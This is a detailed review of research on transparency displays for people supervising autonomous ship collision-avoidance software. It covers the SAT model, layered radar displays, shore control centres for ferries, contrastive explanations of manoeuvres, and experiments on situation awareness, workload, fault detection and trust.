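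Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase workload, but thought designers could offset part of this by having the software do some of the calculation, such as working out a plan's chance of success. Two experiments with software that planned routes for unmanned vehicles, both described in the 2018 update, differed on whether fuller displays slowed people down. In the original, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), people made the best decisions with all three levels and took no longer to make them. In a modified replication by Stowers and colleagues, the fullest display again produced the best decisions, but people took longer. Slower responses may mean that people are struggling with the display or that they are using it to check the plan. A few extra seconds would hardly matter in a crossing with 22 minutes left, but could matter more to a supervisor watching several ships.

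The prediction about trust is the most important for fault detection. Chen and colleagues expected people to trust an agent less if a display reveals that it is unreliable, so transparency would not always raise trust. They wanted people to accept correct advice and refuse wrong advice. They called accepting correct advice a hit and refusing it disuse, and they called accepting wrong advice misuse and refusing it a correct rejection. They added a fifth outcome, in which someone refuses wrong advice but then does something else wrong. For example, an officer might rightly refuse advice to turn late, but then turn towards the other ship. If an experiment measured only whether people refused wrong advice, this would count as a success.

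Researchers therefore have to report separately how people treat correct advice and how they treat wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect decision aid in a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. Showing confidence estimates with the recommendations brought no benefit. Telling people beforehand which features of the task the aid considered made them follow it more, and they performed better. But if an aid is usually right, following it more can raise average performance even when people also accept more of its mistakes.

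Some evidence suggests that explanations can make people less critical. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations encouraged overreliance even when they contained no meaningful new information. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested ship displays in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They found that transparency layers did not improve all levels of awareness, and noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

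An experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles, does not fit any of the predictions neatly. People received a bare suggestion, a suggestion with a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or a suggestion with the reason and the age of the information. Adding the reason made them less complacent and improved their choice of routes, without increasing perceived workload. Adding the age undid the benefit, and people were about as complacent as those given no reason and reported more trust than those given only the reason. The 2018 update suggests that people found the age hard to interpret. This is a problem for ship displays, because a supervisor needs to know how old a sensor reading is to recognise stale data. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, the benefit of giving reasons depended on how prone to complacency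 they had rated themselves.

In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate the SAT model. A later review by Van de Merwe and colleagues looked beyond that model and was more favourable about transparency in general. The SAT model is therefore a useful checklist of what a display could contain, but a poor guide to how much each addition will help.

### Endsley's limits

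Endsley, whose three levels underlie the SAT model, set out limits on transparency in a 2023 article that van de Merwe's talk summarises, including that people can miss useful information among irrelevant information. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues expect that showing a ship's supervisor everything at once would cause overload, so designers have to choose what to leave out. The National Academies describe a stronger view, that people in demanding military situations will be too busy to review an agent's reasoning at all. On that view, people should learn how the agent works in training and review its decisions afterwards.

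Endsley also warns against displaying information without integrating it with the rest of the display. In the two route-planning experiments, Mercado and colleagues conveyed much of the information through the vehicles on the map, while Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below. Only the participants in the Stowers experiment slowed down as transparency increased. The separate area may have slowed them, although the displays also differed in content. On a ship, integration could mean drawing the planned turn on the chart, where the supervisor is already comparing it with the traffic.

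Finally, transparency has little effect if the supervisor cannot control the ship. In the crossing encounter, someone ashore might see that the software has planned no turn but be unable to send a new course in time. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that people need both enough awareness to oversee a system and the ability to correct it promptly. She adds that even an effective transparency display may not help people who have come to rely on the automation and are paying attention to something else.

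### Why understanding is not fault detection

The four stages help explain which faults a transparency display could expose. Suppose the software has the target's position and course right but wrongly concludes that own ship is the stand-on ship. The display shows a target crossing from starboard next to the words "stand on", and a supervisor who knows the rules can see the contradiction. If the software has correctly concluded that own ship must give way but plans to speed up and pass ahead of the target, the supervisor can compare the plan with that conclusion. If the steering fails, the planned turn will not match the ship's heading. In each case the display shows both things the supervisor needs to compare. But it may present faulty reasoning so clearly and plausibly that the supervisor accepts it without checking.

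A fault in acquiring information is harder to catch, as in the earlier example of a target tracked at the wrong speed. The 737 MAX's software worked as designed when it received a false angle-of-attack reading. A display showing that the software was pushing the nose down would have greatly helped the pilots understand what they were counteracting. To reveal that the reading was false, the display would also have needed to show a measurement from another sensor.

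A confidence estimate may not help either if the software calculates it from the same data. A nearby ship with a faulty speed sensor could broadcast a steady but wrong speed over AIS, and software that relied on AIS would have no data to reveal the error. Endsley lists cues that people use to judge information, including its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. She is concerned that a chatbot's fluent answers hide these cues, and a clean line on a chart can hide them too.

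Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations to test their ship displays, varying the type of encounter, the number of ships and the room to manoeuvre. They left out technical failures, so these situations can test whether a display improves understanding but not whether it helps people notice such failures.

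## How transparency displays for ships are designed

Van de Merwe and colleagues designed their transparency layers over several years, starting with officers on working bridges and ending with symbols on a radar screen. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, collects five articles on the project from 2023 and 2024. The project is the easiest of the ship-display projects to follow from start to finish, and its design choices affect which faults a supervisor could see.

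### From the bridge to a list of requirements

The team watched 11 navigators at work and interviewed them on the bridge. They also used the collision regulations, written procedures and sample traffic situations, as van de Merwe explained in the 2023 talk. They then used goal-directed task analysis to turn this material into a list of what a display should contain. In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes the method as starting with the goals a person must accomplish, then identifying the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs.

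In the crossing encounter described earlier, one goal is to keep clear of the target, and one decision is whether own ship must give way. To decide, an officer needs to know the target's bearing, heading and any special status, such as being restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. A supervisor also needs to know which values the software is using and what it has inferred from them. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore analysed the job twice, first as officers do it now and then as a supervisor would do it.

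The second analysis is based on less experience. Navigators know how they avoid collisions, and Sharma had earlier interviewed seven of them to list what they need to know in ordinary navigation. But few navigators have supervised software that avoids collisions for them, so the researchers had to infer much of what a supervisor would need. They checked the results in workshops with other navigators, who probably had little more supervising experience than the first group.

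Procee, Borst and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation*, doubted that a description of tasks is enough for designing a display. They argued that navigation is an "open" system, in which problems will arise that no designer anticipated. So they mapped what a ship can physically do and what limits it. For example, keeping a safe distance from another ship depends on direction and speed. These depend on how fast the ship can turn and accelerate, which depends on its rudder and propeller. A display based on such a map would show officers their remaining options even in a situation nobody had planned for.

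A software fault is often that kind of situation, so the argument matters for fault detection. A list of what navigators need when everything works could easily leave out what they would need during a fault. In practice the two methods overlap, because van de Merwe and colleagues also ended up showing supervisors where own ship has room to manoeuvre.

### From the decision back to the sensors

The task analysis identified the information a supervisor might need, but not how much of it to show or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted this information using the four-stage model. They put the decision first, rather than the sensor data, because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision at all. A supervisor who wants to know why the system chose its plan can go back to the analysis, and then to the raw inputs if that isn't enough. The display has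 no separate layer for carrying out the manoeuvre, because by then the system is only executing a decision.

They illustrated the result on a radar screen with own ship meeting another ship head-on. Each version of the display adds a layer to the one before:

- **Decision.** A line shows own ship's planned track over the next three steps of six minutes each. The label "GW" means that own ship intends to give way. A panel on the left lists the current and next actions, including speed. In the illustration, the next action is a 12-degree turn to starboard.
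- **Analysis.** The target on a collision course is red. A second target, which the software considers important during the manoeuvre, is orange. Short labels give the type of encounter and vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. An indicator around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes, and tables list more target data and the factors used to set a safe speed.
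- **Acquisition.** Green circles mark all the targets the software has identified, with a first classification of each. Tables show the status of the sensors.

If the software planned the 30-degree starboard turn in the crossing encounter, raising the CPA to about 2.3 miles, the decision layer would show a line bending to starboard with "GW" next to own ship. The line would show 18 minutes of track, which is 3.6 miles at 12 knots. After the turn the ships would be closest in about 17 minutes, so the line would just cover the encounter. Without a turn, they would be closest after 22.5 minutes, so the line would end four and a half minutes too soon and the supervisor would have to extend it by eye.

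The analysis layer would turn the target red and label it as a crossing vessel. It would also show whether anything blocked a turn to starboard, but only within the first 1.2 miles. The acquisition layer would add a green circle around the target and the status of the sensors that detected it.

The team refined the design in two workshops, each with two navigators who held active licences. In the first, which lasted a day and a half, the participants reviewed the traffic situations, which a navigator with five years' experience had built in a desktop simulator. They identified the type of encounter, said what own ship should do, and rated how realistic each situation was. In the second, the navigators, who had 5 and 19 years' experience, looked at five situations with the layers switched on and described aloud what they understood. The team used their comments to correct and add to the design.

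The researchers asked the second pair how they thought the system would solve the conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. This is a good way to find confusing symbols, but it encourages people to make sense of the software's plan. A supervisor looking for faults has to be ready to disagree with that plan. The situations were also fairly simple, because own ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time. Van de Merwe and colleagues later tested the layers with 34 navigators.

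### Which layer would expose which fault

The table below shows what each of the three layers would display in the crossing encounter with four different faults. Its entries come from analysis, not from an experiment.

| Fault | Decision layer | Analysis layer | Acquisition layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software has missed the target | A straight track, as on an empty sea | The target is not highlighted, as if it were harmless | No green circle around the target |
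| It applies the wrong rule and stands on | A straight track and a stand-on label | The wrong type of encounter, if that caused the error | Nothing unusual |
| It plans a poor manoeuvre, 30 degrees to port | A track bending to port | Room to turn to starboard instead | Nothing unusual |
| It has own ship's position wrong by a mile | A straight track | A passing distance of 1.4 miles instead of 0.7 | A gap between the radar echo and the AIS symbol, if the display draws both |

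If the software misses a target, the supervisor may still see the target's radar echo beneath the software's symbols. On a display with only the first two layers, an echo without highlighting could mean that the software has judged the ship harmless or has not detected it. The green circles distinguish these cases because an undetected ship has no circle, but a missing circle would be easy to overlook on a crowded screen. If a small boat has no transponder and returns no usable echo, none of the layers will show it, and the supervisor needs a camera or a lookout.

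Once the stand-on label has revealed that the software applied the wrong rule, the analysis layer could help with diagnosis, for example by showing that the software had classed the encounter as overtaking. If the software had instead mistaken the crossing for a head-on encounter, it would still give way and turn to starboard, so the decision layer would look right and only the "HO" label would reveal the error. The error would do no harm in this encounter, but if the next ship crossed from port, the same mistake could make own ship turn when it should hold its course.

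Turning 30 degrees to port would be a poor manoeuvre, but a display that gave only the passing distance would show an improvement, because the CPA rises from 0.71 to 0.96 miles. The planned track shows the problem at once, because it crosses the bow of a vessel that own ship should avoid passing ahead of. A turn that is in the right direction but too small is harder to catch. The 12-degree starboard turn from the illustration would raise the CPA to only 1.4 miles in this encounter, and the supervisor needs the analysis layer to show whether there was room for a bigger turn.

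**A bad position.** Suppose the GPS places own ship one mile east of its true position, and the software takes the target's position from AIS. The target then appears to be 3 miles east of own ship instead of 4, and the formula from the first section gives

CPA = |(−12) × 5 − (−12) × 3| / 16.97 = 24 / 16.97 = 1.41 miles

The software calculates a passing distance above the 1-mile limit, so it holds its course, although the ships will actually pass 0.71 miles apart. The radar echo does not depend on GPS, so it stays in the right place, a mile from the AIS symbol. A supervisor could see this gap if the display drew both, but a display that merged them into one symbol to reduce clutter would hide it. The sensor table would help only if the GPS receiver had reported a problem, as the Royal Majesty's did.

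Showing the decision first lets supervisors read the plan in seconds, which should help them understand the system. But a missed target or a position error shows up reliably only in the last layer, and supervisors have little reason to open that layer while the plan looks normal. Keeping every layer on would bring back the overload the design was meant to avoid.

One compromise would be to move certain exceptions into the minimum display, such as a radar echo that matches no identified target, or two position sources that disagree. The software would then have to detect the mismatch itself, which can fail when both sources share an error, as happened with the Royal Majesty's position alarm. Van de Merwe's talk left open whether supervisors should have to recognise when a system is outside the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should inform them.

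### What students asked for when they saw only a route

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (2023), Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset tested a display with even less on it than the decision layer. It showed a suggested route as a dotted red line on an ECDIS, along with the usual chart and AIS targets. Some commercial decision aids also centre on a suggested manoeuvre. For example, Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring suggests changes of course or speed. Nineteen Swedish navigators tried it in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (2022).

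Madsen and colleagues put seven final-year deck officer students, all with at least two years at sea, in a full bridge simulator. They told the students they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships run by an AI. When a ship needed a person to confirm the AI's intention, the student went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre was necessary. The autopilot would follow the suggested route unless the student intervened. There was actually no AI, and an experienced navigator had drawn all the routes. Each student went through eight encounters in a Norwegian fjord. In four of them the route was deliberately worse than it could have been, though none led to a collision.

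Afterwards the students answered questions on scales that the researchers converted to percentages. They rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87% on average. Their ease of understanding how it reached its suggestions averaged 59%, and their understanding of how it built its picture of the situation averaged 40%. Their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions averaged 44%, with individual answers from 16% to 75%.

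In interviews, the students said they often understood a suggestion without an explanation, because they could look at the traffic and work out what the rules required. Five of the seven found this much harder when the system was dealing with more than one ship. In one encounter, two ships approached from starboard. The suggested route passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but it looked to the students like a turn to port ahead of both. A route line on a chart doesn't show where the other ships will be as own ship follows it.

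That probably explains why all seven students asked for a trial function that would run the situation forward and show the outcome. One proposal had two windows, one animating the suggested manoeuvre and the other showing what would happen if nobody acted. Four students wanted to know which rule the system was applying and why, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. Van de Merwe and colleagues' analysis layer provides much of this information. All seven also wanted to know how the system builds its awareness, which is roughly what the acquisition layer shows. Two wanted several possible manoeuvres ranked by priority, which the three layers do not offer. Madsen and colleagues used some of these ideas in their later simulator study, in which participants preferred the layers that helped with projection.

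The mock-up is good evidence that a bare route can mislead people about the system's intentions, but much weaker evidence about fault detection. Two students reported that none of the suggestions had been misleading, even though half were deliberately poor. The paper doesn't report how often students followed the poor routes. The study also had no fuller display for comparison, so it could not test whether the students were right about what would help them.

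### Overlays and predicted tracks

A supervisor looking at a chart has to match its symbols with the ships outside. Augmented reality removes that step by drawing the symbols over the view. In a 2017 paper, Procee and colleagues proposed a red box around a dangerous ship, a red fence around water to avoid, and green lights along the suggested route, like those on a runway. A headset would keep the symbols aligned with the view outside as the ship moved and the officer's head turned. The paper set out the basis for the design and left simulator tests for later.

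Other groups have tested related displays, usually with few people. Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues (2019) found that wearable displays helped operators in a ship simulator stay on track. Houweling's thesis, *AR me hearties*, used SAGAT to compare the awareness of 17 participants on two display set-ups. *Maritime head-up display (mHUD)* (2025) describes an aluminium ring two metres across, with two rows of LEDs that show where ships, buoys, land and shallow water lie when visibility is poor. Twelve navigation students tried it in a simulator. All three studies were mainly about helping someone navigate, so they don't show whether an overlay can explain what collision avoidance software is doing.

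There is still good reason to expect overlays to help with some faults. If a remote supervisor's camera picture had a box around every ship the software detected, a missed target would appear as a ship without a box. In the bad-position example, the software would calculate the target's bearing as 031 degrees instead of 039, so the box would sit about eight degrees to the left of the real ship. The supervisor could see either error without opening another layer or remembering to cross-check. This is again an inference, and it assumes the camera can pick out the ship, which fog or distance may prevent. Bright boxes might also draw attention away from anything the software left unmarked.

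Ship pilots already use displays that predict a ship's track in their everyday work. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Westin and Lundberg of 69 Swedish pilots who used portable units that predict a ship's course in confined waters. The pilots used the predictions often and valued them, but many had taught themselves to use the tool, and they had trouble understanding how it worked and detecting sensor errors. The survey's design principles call for clear information about the sensors, the prediction model and the uncertainty, which would put some of the acquisition layer next to the track.

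### One supervisor, several ships

When one person supervises several ships, the display also has to help them decide which ship to look at. Saghafian and colleagues searched for empirical studies of human factors and design in maritime automation and found only eight that met their criteria, and not all of those were about remote supervision.

In one of the eight studies, Man and colleagues (2018) gave people ashore the usual bridge tools, including ECDIS, radar and camera pictures, to monitor six cargo ships. Without adaptation, the tools led to poorer awareness, slower decisions and more bias towards accepting what the automation showed, and participants had difficulty verifying information. In another, Veitch and colleagues (2024) had 32 people take over simulated ships. Participants performed worse when they supervised more than one vessel, had less time, or had no decision aid. Navigators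 and computer gamers performed similarly. These findings suggest that a remote operation centre should not simply duplicate a ship's bridge for each vessel, but neither study isolated the effect of transparency.

For a master's project, Jooyoung Park built a working prototype for supervising a fleet based on the experimental passenger ferry milliAmpere2 (*Graphical User Interface Design for a Remote Operator*, 2022). *Designing HMI for remote operation of urban autonomous ferries with CRIOP* (Park, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes a public trial of milliAmpere2 in 2022, which showed that people needed a clear view of the system's status and decisions. The team then designed a display for MF Estelle, a commercial autonomous ferry that entered service in Stockholm in 2023. They found it hard to design around the operator because nobody had yet defined the operator's job.

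After the ferry had been in service for more than a year, the team held a workshop on moving supervision ashore. They used CRIOP, a method for finding human-factors problems in control rooms, and concluded, among other things, that the project needed a comprehensive task analysis. Van de Merwe and colleagues had started with one, but they were designing for a general supervisor and had no ferry to put into service. Park and colleagues had a real ship and a deadline, so they had to learn what the supervisor's job involved after the ferry was already operating.

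Yang (2026), in *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, gives one of the most detailed descriptions of a shore display. The design, for a project in Gothenburg, separates the overview from the details:

- The left screen has a map of the fleet and shows which ferry needs attention.
- The right screen explains the selected problem, with camera views, the system's recommendation, its reasons and confidence, and the available responses.
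- Five smaller screens show one ferry each and accept no commands, so that the operator acts from a single place.

Problems appear in a queue with four levels of urgency. The operator should know about the first, watch the second, decide on the third and act at once on the fourth. To keep the queue short, Yang sends routine events, including ordinary obstacle avoidance, to a log instead. This seems necessary with five ferries, since an operator who had to approve every small turn would have little time for anything else.

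But the queue depends largely on the system detecting its own faults. If a ferry's software misses a kayak, the ferry's entry on the left screen will look normal. The small screens and their camera pictures might reveal the fault if the operator was looking at the right one. Van de Merwe and colleagues' layers have a similar weakness, but the supervisor in that design has only one ship to check.

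Yang reviewed the prototype with two people from the ferry project. They understood the layout but found some text too small and some colours unclear, and noticed that information on the left and right screens did not always match. They also found raw technical values unhelpful. Yang suggests replacing a value such as a signal delay of 28 milliseconds with a word like "stable" or "degraded", and showing the number on request. The word is easier to read, but it makes the operator rely on whoever chose the threshold. An operator who saw only "stable" might miss a slow deterioration that the numbers would have shown.

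A shore display also has to work for someone who has not been following the ship. Zhang and Xu (2025), who reviewed 100 studies on transparency for autonomous ships, found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators of mature systems to intervene so rarely that they lose their skills and their feel for the ship. Such an operator may need to see the plan first, as van de Merwe and colleagues propose, but may also need a quick way to check whether it is based on correct data. The students in Madsen and colleagues' study had as little as a minute to do both.

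### What a design study can establish

A small design study can show that a problem exists. Two reviewers of Yang's prototype could not tell a button from an information card, which gave the designer reason to fix the problem without waiting for a larger sample. Interviews and workshops can also reveal information that the designers had not thought to include. Analysis can find some problems even earlier. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* applied a scenario method to a ferry's prototype shore display, concentrating on the change from automatic to manual control. Such a study can identify where operators might make mistakes, but it cannot measure how often they would.

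A design study also cannot show that people will perform better with the information they ask for. The students all wanted to know how the system builds its awareness, but they might rarely look at a sensor table once they had one. Yang does not claim that the prototype improves awareness, reduces workload or makes ferries safer. Krassa tested two versions of a display with intended users in a 2024 thesis, *Human-Machine Interface onboard Passenger Ferry*. Such tests help a designer improve a display, but only a controlled experiment with planted faults could show that one layer improves fault detection.

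Autonomous ships may enter service before that evidence is available. Aminoff (2025), in *Mapping Human-Centred Design in Innovation-Driven Projects*, assessed an autonomous ferry and its planned remote operation centre on separate scales for technical and human readiness. The ferry prototype was already in real-world trials, but the work on its human operators was less advanced.

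## Experiments on whether navigators understand the system better

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested transparency layers on 34 navigators. Situation awareness improved as the display showed more, and mental workload did not increase. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and would do next. Madsen and colleagues published a simulator study of similar layers around the start of 2025, and their results were less consistent.

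### What the 34 navigators did

The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, but did not steer. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The researchers measured situation awareness, workload and how long the navigators took to understand the system's decisions and plans.

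In their 2023 groundwork for the experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues defined complexity narrowly, by own ship's room to manoeuvre. A situation was simple if own ship could turn in any direction, and complex if something, such as a buoy or another vessel, was in the way. Own ship never faced two collision threats at once. This limits what the experiment can show, because the students in Madsen's 2023 mock-up had the most trouble with encounters involving several ships.

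The preparatory work also left out bad weather and technical failures, and nothing in the published design suggests that the researchers later added a fault to any of the 16 situations. If they did not, a navigator who believed everything on the screen could have done very well.

### Better awareness without more workload

Some improvement in awareness was almost inevitable, because navigators can more easily answer a question about how the system has classified a target when the letters "HO" (head-on) appear next to it. However, the extra symbols could have overloaded the navigators or made the useful symbols harder to find.

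The finding of no difference in workload is more convincing because complex traffic did increase workload in the same experiment, so the measure could detect a change in how demanding the task was. If the extra information had been about as burdensome as a blocked escape route, the researchers would probably have seen an increase.

The experiment could still have missed a smaller increase in workload. If each navigator used all four levels of transparency, a sample of 34 would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the change in workload varies between navigators. The experiment could easily have missed an increase half that size. Such an increase might not matter in one encounter, but it could over a long watch, which an experiment with 16 separate situations can't reproduce.

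### Why reasoning helped in restricted water

Complex situations reduced awareness, increased workload and lengthened comprehension time regardless of the display, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 situation awareness (understanding). Navigators with transparent displays therefore understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic.

The crossing encounter from earlier sections shows how this could happen. Suppose a fish farm close to starboard prevents own ship from making its usual turn. The software instead slows the ship from 12 knots to 6, which raises the CPA to 2.7 miles and lets the target pass well ahead. With only the decision layer, the supervisor sees a straight track, a give-way label and a lower speed, and may wonder why the ship isn't turning. The analysis layer shows that own ship has no room to turn to starboard, which explains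 why it slows instead.

This example also suggests a reason for caution about the result. The researchers made situations complex by restricting own ship's room to manoeuvre, and their analysis layer has an indicator that shows this restriction. The display might help much less when three ships converge and the hard part is working out how each will respond to the others.

Transparency did not cancel out the effect of complexity on levels 1 and 3 of situation awareness. The display's design may explain the result for level 3, projection. The 2023 version draws own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, but van de Merwe and colleagues describe no matching tracks for the other ships. A navigator still has to work out where those ships will be when own ship reaches each point on its track. An obstacle makes that harder because own ship may have to take a less familiar route.

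### The extra time

The longer comprehension time may explain why workload did not change. People who can take as long as they like over a display can handle more information by reading for longer, without working harder. With a fixed deadline, they would have to read faster or skip something, which might increase their workload or reduce their awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care when using transparency in time-critical applications.

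An extra ten seconds of reading would hardly matter in the crossing example. But a supervisor ashore who has just switched to an unfamiliar ship and has one minute to decide would lose a sixth of that time.

The delay occurred when the display showed the software's reasoning, which a supervisor needs to spot a wrong rule or a poor choice of manoeuvre. Removing the reasoning would make the software's plan quicker to read but harder to question.

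### Layers in a ship simulator

Madsen and colleagues tested their layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of the operation. They measured situation awareness with SAGAT, freezing the simulation to question participants, and also asked how satisfied participants were with each layer.

Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness. This fits the 2023 findings, in which all seven students wanted a function that would project the traffic's movement. Preference alone is weak evidence of benefit, since people can like a display that does not help them. But *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a set of slides summarising this line of work, also lists improved level 3 awareness and better performance with transparency layers. It describes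 the system's projection as the most important thing to show.

The results were less favourable at the other levels, so the layers did not improve awareness uniformly. Madsen and colleagues concluded that designers need to balance the information they present against what users can take in.

They also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which could be appropriate or harmful. A supervisor who sees that the software has found the target, understood the rule and planned a safe turn should leave it alone, and a good display would make this more common. But a supervisor might also stop assessing the traffic because the screen already shows an assessment. To tell the two apart, researchers need trials in which the software is wrong. Madsen's slides include the line "Refrain from intervention when necessary". The wording is ambiguous, but if it refers to supervisors who let a manoeuvre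 go ahead when they should have stopped it, at least some of the passivity he has seen was harmful.

### Why the results differ

The two studies share an author, Koen van de Merwe, but they differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | van de Merwe and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 navigators | Nautical students and licensed navigators |
| Task | Interpret the system's information in 16 traffic situations | Take part in simulator trials |
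| How they organised the layers | By stages of the system's processing | By Endsley's levels of awareness |
| Effect on awareness | Improvement, with complexity cancelled out at level 2 | Uneven, with the clearest benefit at level 3 |
| Cost | Longer comprehension time | Tendency towards passive decision-making |

Time pressure seems the most likely explanation. The 2023 paper describes participants judging how understandable a situation is and leaves "a dynamic collision avoidance context" for later, which suggests that the 34 navigators worked from still pictures. Reading every label on a still picture only takes longer, but in a running simulation the traffic keeps moving while the supervisor reads. A layer could then improve projection, by projecting for the supervisor, but leave less time to look at the ships themselves.

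The content of the displays could also account for much of the difference. In the 2023 design, even the minimum display includes the planned track. If the 2024 experiment used the same minimum, all the navigators already had some help with projection (level 3), and the extra layers mostly added reasons and inputs. Madsen and colleagues included simulations, which support projection far more than a planned track on a radar screen does. On this reading, each study found its clearest benefit where its display added the most, and the results hardly conflict.

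The results also depend on what the questions cover. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to know whether navigators understood the agent's reasoning, which a transparency display shows directly. SAGAT questions normally cover the whole situation, including the traffic. A participant might know more about the software and less about a ship on the port quarter, and a single score for level 1 or level 2 could hide both changes by averaging them.

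The lack of a uniform benefit may be partly due to chance. A study that compares several layers at three levels of situation awareness makes many comparisons, and a real but modest benefit will often go undetected in some of them. Mixing students with licensed navigators makes this more likely, because differences in experience add variation unrelated to the display.

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by showing the same people the same layers and asking them the same questions, with the traffic frozen in half the trials and moving in the other half. If the benefit at levels 1 and 2 disappeared only in moving traffic, time pressure would be the main cause.

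### Explaining why the software didn't do something else

More recent work has tried to make the software's reasoning quicker to understand. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) adds contrastive explanations to van de Merwe and colleagues' layers, telling the supervisor why the software chose one manoeuvre over another. For example, a navigator who would have held course is told why the software chose to turn, without having to read everything it considered.

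The method depends on how the software makes its choice. It generates many possible tracks by changing the autopilot's course and speed, and gives each track a cost for each of several things, such as collision risk, breaking the rules and leaving the planned course. It then adds up the costs and chooses the track with the lowest total. To explain the choice, a program compares the chosen track t with an alternative a. For each cost f, it calculates

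advantage of t = f(a) − f(t)

and keeps only the costs for which the result is positive. It chooses the largest of these and converts it into something a navigator would recognise, such as a passing distance, which it puts into a prepared sentence.

Here is how this could work in the crossing encounter. The costs are invented, but the passing distances are those calculated earlier.

| Cost | Turn 30 degrees to starboard (chosen) | Hold course | Advantage of turning |
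|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | 38 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Leaving the planned course | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| Total | 14 | 55 | 41 |

The largest advantage of turning is the lower collision risk, so the explanation would be that turning increases the passing distance from 0.7 to 2.3 miles. It would leave out the rules, because that advantage is smaller, and the longer route, because that is a disadvantage.

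The program can only give reasons in favour of the manoeuvre the software has chosen. This keeps the explanation short, but it is a serious weakness when the supervisor is looking for faults. Suppose badly set costs made the software turn 30 degrees to port, across the target's bow. That turn would still raise the CPA slightly, so an explanation that compared it with holding course could truthfully cite a greater passing distance. The supervisor would have to notice from the track, or from a comparison with a starboard turn, that the manoeuvre was bad.

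A bigger gap is that the faults that most need attention could produce no explanation. The program produces its explanations when it predicts that the software will first depart from the autopilot's course or speed. If the software has missed a target, or wrongly concluded that the target will pass clear, it may never plan a departure, and the supervisor then gets no explanation.

Jose and colleagues tested the method on four experienced officers who held or had held management-level certificates. The officers watched videos of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several, and could pause and rewind them. They accepted the proposed manoeuvre in 12 of 16 cases and declined it in four. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two approaching ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the rules.

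Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions. They generally found the explanations useful for supervising the software and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for the decision. This may be partly because the interface lacked the camera view and the radar and chart tools that officers normally use.

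The officers also suggested that explanations could slow their reactions. Jose and colleagues interpret this as increased workload, although they did not measure workload separately. Slower reactions are more similar to the longer comprehension time in the 2024 experiment. As in that experiment, the benefit of explanations seemed to depend on complexity. One officer hardly read the explanation in the first encounter because the track was clear enough, while another thought explanations could reduce reaction time when several ships were involved. This is a reason to let supervisors request explanations, an option the researchers propose to study next.

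The study is best treated as a trial of the method. It had no comparison group without explanations and did not test awareness. The software was given the exact positions of the other ships, which ruled out the sensor faults that would be hardest to see. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the officers' enthusiasm may have come partly from novelty.

### How trust changes during an encounter

Researchers often measure trust alongside understanding, but it is a different thing, and more of it is not always better.

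In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance scenarios*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) tracked the trust of 26 people with varied maritime experience as an autonomous ship dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust grew gradually while the ship followed its route, fell sharply while the system chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. The researchers used a linear mixed model, a statistical method that accounts for some people being more trusting than others to begin with.

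Participants trusted the ship more when it followed the rules and manoeuvred at a suitable time. They trusted it less when it acted at the last moment or very early. Distrust of early action could cause trouble because acting early is often good seamanship. In the crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn made at once gives about twice the passing distance of the same turn made 15 minutes later, but a supervisor who isn't yet worried about the target may see the early turn as a mistake. A display that showed which target the turn was for, and how close the ships would otherwise pass, might prevent an unnecessary intervention.

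Song and colleagues also found that four aspects of trust, namely dependability, predictability, faith and anthropomorphism (how humanlike the system seems), combined into a single judgement of the system's competence, while a fifth, safety, remained separate. So a drop in trust halfway through a manoeuvre may be partly due to another ship being close, and people might feel much the same about a human officer. Their model also links trust at each stage to trust at earlier stages, so a supervisor's first impression could affect how they judge the manoeuvre later.

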